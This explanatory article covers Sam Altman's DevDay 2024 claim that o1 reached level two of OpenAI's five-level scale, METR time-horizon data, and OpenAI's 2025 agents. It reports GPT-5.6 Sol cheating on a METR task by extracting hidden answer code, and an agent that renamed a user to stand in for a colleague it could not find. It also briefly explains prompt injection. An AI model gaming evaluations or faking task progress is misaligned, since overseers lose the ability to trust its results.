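# Sam Altman's DevDay 2024 forecast: o1 as a level-two reasoner, with agents to follow

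## What Altman said at DevDay, and the five-level scale he used

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, closed the company's DevDay conference for software developers in San Francisco on 1 October 2024. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, interviewed him on stage. Altman said that OpenAI's newest model, o1, had reached the second of five levels on the company's scale of AI progress, that the third was near, and that two years of very steep progress lay ahead.

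OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other people use the term differently. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. It uses more time and computing power to get a better answer. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1. An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as placing a phone call, editing a file or clicking through a website, rather than only replying, as a chatbot does.

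OpenAI kept the event small, with no media invited and no livestream, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI DevDay* (2024). At the time, o1-preview, the first public version of o1, had been out for under three weeks. OpenAI released the videos only on 17 December, according to a notice on its developer forum, *OpenAI just released the videos from DevDay 2024* (2024). Until then, the public record consisted of notes from the room and shaky recordings, which people ran through transcription software. The fullest result is Latent Space's podcast episode *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). A second transcript of *Building AGI in Real Time* (2024), made with the speech-recognition program Whisper, differs from it in places, and a few of the differences matter.

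### The predictions

Weil began by asking how close OpenAI was to AGI. Altman replied that this had become hard to answer. He said anyone could see what was missing when the company's best work was a robotic hand that handled a Rubik's Cube or a program that played the video game Dota. Now the word had become so overloaded that OpenAI was trying to stop using it and to talk about levels instead: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Altman said "we clearly got to level two with o1". He called o1 a very smart model that could do impressive "cognitive tasks" but did not feel like AGI in a few important ways. The Latent Space transcript has "Python tasks", which would limit the claim to programming. The Whisper transcript has "cognitive", as does a transcript of clips from the commentary video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024).

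The next level, level three, was agents. Altman said OpenAI would be able to make its model "very agent-like" in "the not distant future", but he gave no date. He expected the result to feel surprisingly capable, though he thought most of the audience would still not call it an AGI. He may have added that OpenAI would do it "pretty quickly", but one transcript has "we do that" and the other has "we did that", and only the first wording is a forecast.

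After agents, Altman expected a system that could greatly speed up scientific discovery, which he considered a very important part of having an AGI. He felt "a little bit less certain" about this step, then added "but not a long time". He compared o1 with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched eleven months earlier, and predicted "very steep progress" over the next year and the next two years. Both transcripts garble his next words, which most likely meant that he could not see further ahead with much certainty.

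Altman made a more specific claim later, after developers had asked when o1 would get basic features it still lacked. He placed o1 at the equivalent of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, and said OpenAI knew how to get from there to the equivalent of GPT-4. He told developers to come back in a year and expect "way more of a year of improvement" than the one from GPT-4 Turbo to o1. The end of that sentence is unintelligible in the Latent Space transcript, so the missing model name here comes from the commentary video. The video's narrator paraphrased the promise as a gap "as big" as the previous one, although Altman had promised a bigger one.

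Weil and then Altman turned to agents. Weil said o1 and its successors would make agents possible, because a model that can reason can break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them. He expected this to become big in 2025. Willison's live blog from the room confirms that Weil made these remarks. Altman described giving an agent a job and having it "think for the equivalent of multiple days of human effort" while dealing with other people and its surroundings. He said people would ask for something that would have taken them a month and get it in an hour. They would run ten such jobs at once, then a thousand, and "by 2030 or whatever" they would look back and find this normal.

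That passage uses two measures of time, and understanding the later history of agents requires distinguishing them. One is how long the task would take a person (days, a month), and the other is how long the machine works without help (an hour). Altman's 2030 is the date by which people would take a thousand parallel agents for granted, so the first month-long job done in an hour would have to come earlier, though he did not say how much earlier.

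Altman mostly thought OpenAI would not build special models for agents. Tool use needed some work, he said, but the best reasoning models would "also be the best" models for agents. The whole forecast rests on the theory that progress at level two carries over to level three without a separate breakthrough. Asked what held back agents that control a computer, he named "safety and alignment", meaning whether such a system reliably does what its user intends. He said OpenAI was getting "pretty close" on capability, and the framework of safety and trust would be the "long haul". Willison took this as a reference to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and the agent obeys them as if its user had written them.

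### Three wordings of one scale

Altman named the levels on stage but did not define them. Willison looked for an OpenAI page that did and found only news stories. The levels had become public in July 2024, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* described a company meeting at which OpenAI had shown them to its staff. Two wordings date from that week. Axios reproduced the text of OpenAI's short slide in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), and an OpenAI spokesperson gave Bloomberg a fuller account.

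| Level | Slide wording | Bloomberg wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
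| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

A third description of level two appears in a research paper on the "Five Levels" that OpenAI drafted but never published. In a September 2024 version that WIRED later saw, OpenAI described level two as tasks that might take a trained expert an hour, and judged that some models were only approaching it. Within weeks, Altman said the level had "clearly" been reached.

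The draft paper may describe the models OpenAI had before o1 came out, in which case there is no discrepancy to explain. But the definitions also set different standards. The slide's "human-level" doesn't specify which human or which problems, so a model that reasons better than an average adult could pass. The spokesperson's definition in Bloomberg requires the ability of someone with a doctorate, but only for "basic" problems and without tools. The draft paper's standard, what an expert can do in an hour, is harder to meet because a trained person can use that time to look things up, run calculations and check the result. In October 2024, o1 could not yet call outside software, though Weil told the developers that this feature, known as function calling, would arrive by the end of the year. Its absence counts a good deal against o1 under the draft paper's definition, but hardly at all under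 the spokesperson's, which assumes a person without tools.

The two wordings differ even more at level three. On the morning of DevDay, OpenAI demonstrated a voice assistant that phoned a strawberry seller, played by an employee, and ordered 400 chocolate-covered strawberries for delivery to the venue. Told to keep the bill under $1,500, it agreed to $1,415.92. The assistant was taking actions, so by the slide wording OpenAI had a level-three system on stage hours before Altman put level three in the future, and that system used the company's speech technology, not o1. By the Bloomberg wording, a two-minute phone call falls far short of several days of work. Altman evidently had something like the longer definition in mind, since he talked of days of human effort, but he meant the time a person would need, while the spokesperson meant the time the agent would run. An agent that finished a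 week's worth of human work in twenty minutes would meet Altman's description but not the spokesperson's.

Level four has a smaller version of the same problem. Many tools, including spreadsheets, "aid in invention", which is different from coming up with the innovation.

### The unpublished paper and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI held back a paper that might have settled some of this. Sources told WIRED that the company's contract with Microsoft was among the reasons, but OpenAI denied it. No public evidence shows which account is right, though the contract did give OpenAI a reason to be careful with any definition of AGI.

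When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license "pre-AGI technologies" to it. According to OpenAI's published description of its structure, the board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any such system. Goldman, in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024), pointed out that everything would then change to OpenAI's advantage. OpenAI therefore stood to gain a great deal of money from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. A paper with OpenAI's name on it that placed the company's best models below level two of five would have been awkward to explain away if the board had wanted to declare AGI soon afterwards.

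The two companies had already agreed on a different kind of test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how it became public. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum returns due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. So at the time of DevDay, OpenAI's charter defined AGI by what systems can do, its contract with Microsoft defined it by potential profit, and the five-level scale did not mention AGI.

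In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. On 27 April 2026 they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

### Is it a scale at all?

The main complaint about the five levels is that nobody outside OpenAI can tell when a system has reached one. The company attached no tests, pass marks or list of tasks. Axios suspected AI companies of moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. Goldman asked whether AGI would come at level five, at level four if an AI helped to cure cancer, or at some unannounced level six. OpenAI also judged its own progress. In July its executives told staff that they were at level one and close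 to level two, and in October its chief executive announced that they had reached level two. Nobody else could check that announcement except against o1's scores on tests designed for other purposes.

A separate objection is that numbered levels imply an order, and it is not obvious that these capabilities have one. Many people who could not solve doctoral-level problems can work independently for days. Grocery stores and taxi companies run well without employees who have doctorates, so an AI might do the work of an organization (level five) without being a reasoner in the Bloomberg sense (level two). An AI might also come up with new ideas before anyone could trust it to work alone for a week. On this view, the five levels are different uses of AI, which a company could reach in almost any order.

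OpenAI's executives told Bloomberg through the spokesperson that the scale was a work in progress, which they might adjust after comments from employees, investors and the board. Axios gave the company some credit for trying to define a vague term on which it and its rivals were spending billions. In a rival scale from November 2023, Google DeepMind's researchers graded AI by how well it performs compared with people, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and put every general system of the day in the bottom grade. OpenAI graded AI by the kind of work it does, which is closer to what a customer or a regulator wants to know.

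Altman and Weil gave a reason for placing agents after reasoners, the step that matters most here. They argued that an agent that cannot break a problem into parts will go wrong early and stay wrong, so better reasoning should come before reliable long tasks. This is an engineering claim that can be tested, and it does not depend on the rest of the scale. They gave no comparable argument for the step from agents to innovators, and Altman soon had doubts about that step himself.

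### The forecast restated

Altman had already presented these ideas on 18 September 2024, six days after o1-preview came out, at an investor event where T-Mobile was announcing a partnership with OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). McKay (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI*, recorded the same five levels and the same comparison of o1 to GPT-2. Altman told the investors that moving from level one to level two had taken a while, but that level two would lead quickly to level three. McKay's summary lists chatbots as the "current state" and reasoners as "emerging with o1". If that reflects what Altman said, he became noticeably surer over the following two weeks that o1 had reached level two, with no new model in between.

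In November he went through the levels again with Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, on the firm's *How To Build The Future*. He called them "our best guess roughly of the order of things", a more modest description than he had given at DevDay. He said OpenAI thought it had reached level two with o1. Agents, he said, would do longer tasks, interact repeatedly with their environment, work together and ask people for help when they needed it, and "we're gonna get there faster than people expect". Asking for help is a new part of the definition and loosens it, because an agent that stops every hour with a question could now qualify.

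Altman also changed his mind about the step from agents to innovators. He had been telling people that it would be much harder than the step from reasoners to agents and would need new ideas of medium size or larger. Then, at an o1 hackathon, a start-up that makes computer-aided design software had the model repeatedly improve an aircraft wing section, from a shape that would not fly to one with competitive lift. That demonstration and a few others persuaded him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" out of existing models by using them creatively. This is a generous reading of the hackathon entry, which came third, as Tan recalled. It is also hard to reconcile with a numbered scale, because Altman was impressed by something like level-four work from a level-two model.

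Altman gave the most definite version of the forecast in January 2025, in a blog post called "Reflections". In its central sentence, quoted by VentureBeat (2025), he wrote that 2025 may be when the first AI agents "join the workforce" and make a real difference to what companies produce. Weil had named the year at DevDay. Altman now named it too and tied it to an effect that could in principle be measured, though he kept the "may". He also wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and he told Bloomberg at about the same time that AGI would probably arrive during the new American president's term, which ends in January 2029. Some of his followers decided that OpenAI had already built it. Fortune (2025) reported that by 20 January Altman was asking them to lower their expectations by a factor of a hundred.

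## o1 as a level-two reasoner, and the models that followed

At the time of DevDay, the only o1 models OpenAI's customers could use were o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI released the full o1, which had produced most of the scores it advertised, on 5 December 2024. The full model was much better than o1-preview at mathematics and programming but only slightly better at science.

### How o1 differed from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

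GPT-4 Turbo and its successor GPT-4o start answering at once. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spend about the same computation on each, so a hard question gets little more computation than an easy one unless the answer is long. Asking such a model to think step by step helps, because it can build on the text of each step. But these models learned mostly by imitating human writing, which rarely includes the writer's false starts.

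OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1's intermediate text useful. A grader checks the model's many attempts at a problem, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. OpenAI has not published its full training method. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through this training to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one was failing.

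The same post plots o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam against the computation used in training and, separately, against the computation used for each answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both plots. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again. But OpenAI now had two ways to improve accuracy, and it could use the second on a model it had already trained. This probably explains much of Altman's confidence that steep progress would follow.

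OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore had to judge o1's reasoning mainly by its answers.

### The launch results

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics exam, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
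| GPQA diamond science questions, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA diamond, most common answer of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

The AIME is a 15-problem exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. OpenAI advertised an o1 score that would place it among the top 500 students in the country. But o1 reached that score, 13.9, only when a scoring model picked the best of 1,000 answers to each problem. With one attempt per problem, as students get, it averaged 11.1. The o1-preview model that customers could use averaged fewer than seven.

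In simulated Codeforces contests, which allowed ten submissions per problem, o1 did better than 89% of human competitors and o1-preview better than 62%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules. It reached the 49th percentile with 50 submissions per problem and would have won a gold medal with 10,000. It could therefore often generate a correct program but fail to select it for submission.

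GPQA diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer them, and they scored just under 70%. The o1-preview model beat that score on a single attempt, so this launch result best supports what Altman said about level two.

### Was this human-level problem solving?

The slide's wording requires only "human-level" problem-solving, and o1-preview has a good case for meeting that standard. In the commentary video *OpenAI*, the narrator proposed a sensible test, which was whether it is now easier to invent a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails, or one that the adult solves and o1 fails. He thought the first had become easier, but he knew the second was also possible because he had written SimpleBench, a set of puzzles on which people still beat the models.

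Under the Bloomberg wording, a level-two system can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. GPQA comes close to testing this, but o1-preview beat the experts by only a few points, and its lead came from physics, where it scored 89%, compared with 66% in biology and 60% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a person with a doctorate "in all respects". Altman's claim is defensible under this wording, mostly because it covers only "basic" problem-solving.

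Exam scores also turned out to be a poor guide to how well models do research work. SciCode consists of 80 programming problems from scientific research, divided into 338 smaller ones that a model has to solve and then combine. The video gives o1-preview's score as 7.7%, which was still a clear improvement on other models. The narrator objected that SciCode was a better test of level four than of level two, which seems fair, since few people with doctorates could solve these problems unaided outside their own field.

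A more serious objection is that o1 might only have been matching problems to familiar patterns. GSM-Symbolic, a paper published by Apple researchers in October 2024, tested models on rewritten school-level word problems. Changing the names and numbers barely affected o1-preview, but adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average, lowered its score by about 17 percentage points. Other models' scores fell further, but a competent adult should not often be misled by such remarks.

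*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on the moderately difficult ones, and both kinds failed on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help much.

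Alex Lawsen replied with a short paper that listed Anthropic's model Claude as co-author. A tower of *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and Apple had asked for every move. Lawsen argued that the models were running out of space, and that they could write a short program to produce the moves when asked for one. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet Apple had counted them as failures. Lawsen later said that the paper was partly a joke and contained mistakes. Apple was wrong to count the unsolvable puzzles, but the argument about space is weaker, because the models were already failing at around ten discs, and 1,023 moves would have fitted.

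These failures matter less for level two than the argument about them suggested. Most people with doctorates would also make a mistake somewhere in a list of a thousand moves written without tools. All three wordings of the level concern which problems a system can solve, not whether it solves them as a person would. But Apple's experiments do show that o1-preview's ability was more uneven than its exam scores implied, which makes the word "clearly" hard to defend.

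### METR's time horizon and the one-hour mark

The draft paper defines level two by tasks that might take a trained expert an hour. The best available way to check whether a model meets this standard is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, devised the measure.

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that they earn extra for speed or success, and fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or take more than eight hours. METR uses the geometric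 mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It uses estimates where it has no reliable human times.

Next, a model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. For 80% reliability the tasks must be shorter: if β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

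METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the models usually finish them several times faster.

On METR's original set of tasks, o1-preview had a horizon of about 22 minutes and o1 about 39. Both fall short of the draft paper's one-hour threshold, even though the horizon uses a lenient standard of succeeding half the time. These numbers fit OpenAI's judgement in that draft, that some models were approaching level two, better than Altman's claim that o1 had "clearly" reached it.

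These horizon estimates are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which would leave o1 just under an hour. A systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An upward shift of that size would put o1 at 90 minutes, but o1-preview at only about 51. The fitted curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Failing every task lasting two to four hours pulled its whole curve down.

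METR's tasks also favour the models in some ways. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the newsletter Transformer, objects that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, the half most like real work. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight. METR's human testers lacked background knowledge for the tasks, so an expert in a familiar job would often have been quicker than the recorded time.

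o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was the company's first model with a time horizon clearly longer than one hour. METR estimated it at 94 minutes on the original tasks and 121 minutes (95% interval 74 to 201) on a revised set. If the draft paper's definition is right, Altman announced level two about six months early.

### Was the next year's improvement bigger?

Altman had promised developers a bigger improvement by the next DevDay than the one from GPT-4 Turbo to o1. When OpenAI held that event in October 2025, its main model was GPT-5, released in August. GPT-5 replaced the o-series with a system that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model.

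On GPQA diamond the improvement looks smaller. GPT-4o, standing in for the slightly weaker GPT-4 Turbo, scored 50.6%, o1-preview 73.3% and GPT-5 85.7%. The gain roughly halved, from 23 points to 12, but a model at 73% has only 27 points left to gain. Measured by the share of wrong answers, progress held steady, with each step cutting that share by a factor of about 1.9, from 49.4% to 26.7% and then to 14.3%.

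o3 scored about 92% on the 2024 AIME, seven months after o1-preview scored 45%. That was a bigger jump than the one from GPT-4o to o1-preview, and it left almost no room for GPT-5 to score higher. Once models solve nearly every problem on a test, a small improvement and an enormous one produce the same score, and the few remaining errors may be faults in the test.

The time horizon has no fixed upper limit, so it suits this comparison better. On the original tasks, GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, o1-preview about 22 and GPT-5 138:

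- GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview, ten months: 22 / 8.5 ≈ 2.6 times
- o1-preview to GPT-5, eleven months: 138 / 22 ≈ 6.3 times

The horizon doubled about every seven months in the first period and about every four in the second. On the revised tasks, METR lowered its estimate for GPT-4 Turbo to 3.6 minutes and raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 214. With these estimates, the horizon grew by a larger factor in the second period if o1-preview's was below 28 minutes, the geometric mean of the two. If o1-preview's stayed near 22 minutes, the horizon would have grown 6.1-fold in the first period and 9.7-fold in the second. So Altman's prediction still holds on the revised tasks, though by a smaller margin.

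Equal ratios may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Most of the gain from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview was within that 2-to-30-minute range, while most of the subsequent gain to GPT-5 was above it, which further favours Altman's forecast.

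People following these figures at the time were less impressed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. He saw no "very large jumps", though he had thought much faster progress possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for letters and advice might have noticed no acceleration.

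Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such disputes have no proper answer, because no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. That is true of improvement in general. But Altman was talking to software developers, and he was right as measured by the time horizon, which is a reasonable scale for their kind of work.

### To GPT-6 Astra

At DevDay 2024, Altman forecast very steep progress over the next two years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a month before that period ended. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 processors, its largest training run so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

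OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. Those tests are now useless for measuring further progress, as the AIME had become a year earlier. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's combined index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed Fable by three points in software engineering.

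By then METR was also running out of hard tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains, and the best models were failing very few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at its release in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

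When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year. A week is well above the 16 hours at which the earlier tasks became unreliable, so the exact length is less certain than the upward trend.

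These figures allow a rough check of Altman's boldest comparison, that o1 was the new GPT-2 and a new GPT-4 would follow. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and the original GPT-4's was between 3.5 and 5.4 minutes, depending on the set of tasks, so the horizon grew 100- to 160-fold in four years. Going from o1-preview's 22 minutes to a 40-hour week is an increase of about 110-fold in two years. Altman never said what he would count as equivalent, and the figures at both ends of this calculation are uncertain, but they don't make his comparison look exaggerated.

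Models improved more slowly on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. They also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

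Astra also relies much less on a written chain of thought than o1 did. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that the model's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. That is roughly the same as o1-preview's time horizon with its reasoning written out in full, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were different from METR's.

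## OpenAI's 2025 agents for browsing and research

OpenAI released three general-purpose agents in the first seven months of 2025: Operator in January, deep research in February and ChatGPT agent in July. Altman's forecast came true within four months of DevDay if level three means "systems that can take actions", as the slide worded it. None of the three agents came close to meeting Bloomberg's wording, which requires taking actions for a user over several days. Deep research and ChatGPT agent usually finished within half an hour, and OpenAI found that Operator worked best on short, repeatable tasks.

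### Operator

Operator was a computer-use agent that worked as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI released it on 23 January 2025 as a "research preview" for Americans on the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Operator* how much it resembled a demonstration Anthropic had released in October 2024, the same month as DevDay.

A user could ask Operator to order groceries, fill in a form or book a campsite, and could run several tasks at once. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that every task in the launch demonstrations was already easy without an agent.

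OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop in which the model received a screenshot, wrote a chain of thought about it and earlier screenshots, and then clicked, scrolled or typed. The next screenshot showed whether the action had worked. The loop continued until the model judged the task finished or needed the user. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained Operator to ask for approval before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an e-mail. Users had to enter passwords and payment details themselves, and Operator declined banking transactions.

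This design lets the agent use any website built for people, but it has to read everything visually from the screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator almost always copied long strings, such as passwords for software services, by retyping what it saw, and it often got characters wrong. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts. GPT-4o, the model it was built on, had succeeded 86% of the time in an earlier version of the test that did not depend on reading a screen.

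Operator's reliability also varied widely between tasks that a person would find about equally easy. In ten attempts at each task, it created a shopping list in a to-do app every time but found a suitable house on a property website only three times. It found a London concert hall eight times out of ten when the user gave exact hours and mentioned the website's filters, and three times without those hints.

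Altman predicted that the best reasoning models would also be the best for agents. Operator is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added reasoning through further reinforcement learning. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced that model with one based on o3.

### Deep research

Deep research, OpenAI's second agent, supports Altman's theory better. It was released on 2 February 2025 and ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI trained deep research with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, but on tasks that required a web browser and Python.

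The user gave deep research a question, such as a request for a competitive analysis or advice on which commuter bike to buy. The model planned a search, read web pages and PDFs, changed its plan when it hit a dead end, ran calculations, and wrote a report with citations. Each job took 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Deep research only read and wrote, so it had no purchases or e-mails for the user to confirm. It counts as an agent under the slide's wording only if searching the web is an action.

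Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, where o1 had scored 9.1%. But deep research could browse and run code, so its higher score reflects better tools as well as a better model.

OpenAI said deep research did in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. Altman had described a larger speedup at DevDay, with a month's work done in an hour. In OpenAI's own tests on expert tasks, the agent's success rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours a person would need, so human working time is an imperfect guide to what such an agent can do. OpenAI also warned that deep research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling rumours from authoritative sources, and often failed to convey uncertainty. A user who had to check the report would save less time than the running time suggests.

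### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI merged Operator and deep research on 17 July 2025, after noticing that people were giving Operator many jobs that suited deep research better. Operator couldn't write a detailed report, and deep research couldn't log in to a website or click through it.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a model with its own virtual computer, which had a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a command line for running code, and connections to services such as Gmail. The model chose among these tools as it worked, so it no longer had to do everything by looking at the screen. OpenAI's example tasks included planning and buying a Japanese breakfast for four, and analysing three competitors and making slides about them. The agent asked permission before consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it or take over the browser at any time.

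Most ChatGPT Agent jobs took 5 to 30 minutes, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent to Automate Online Tasks and Enhance Productivity*. Users could schedule a finished job to repeat every week, but that isn't the same as spending several days on a task in the sense Bloomberg described.

Each of the three agents fell well short of people on at least one test with a published human score:

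| Agent | Test | Agent's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OSWorld (tasks across a whole computer) | 38.1% | 72.4% |
| Operator | WebArena (tasks on imitation websites) | 58.1% | 78.2% |
| Deep research | GAIA (questions that need browsing and other tools) | 67.4% | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent | SpreadsheetBench (editing real spreadsheets) | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The GAIA human score comes from the test's creators. Many of the test's answers had leaked online, so OpenAI blocked several websites to keep deep research from finding them.

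OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent beat people by a wide margin on DSBench, a test of realistic data science tasks. The agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts, compared with 51.5% for deep research. People who tried BrowseComp gave up on most of the questions after two hours. On OpenAI's internal test of professional tasks, such as building a loan repayment schedule, experts judged the agent's work at least as good as a skilled person's in about half the cases.

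### Tests on office and freelance work

Outside researchers got much worse results when they gave agents whole jobs. TheAgentCompany, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in December 2024, simulates a small software firm with file storage, a code repository, a chat system and colleagues played by language models. The agent receives 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration, and earns partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The best model at first, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% in 2025. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name.

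The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, is closer to the Bloomberg wording because its jobs are longer. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, and the median was about 11. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's version. The best agent, made by the start-up Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, and ChatGPT agent passed on 1.3%. Agents often delivered incomplete work, amateurish work or unusable files.

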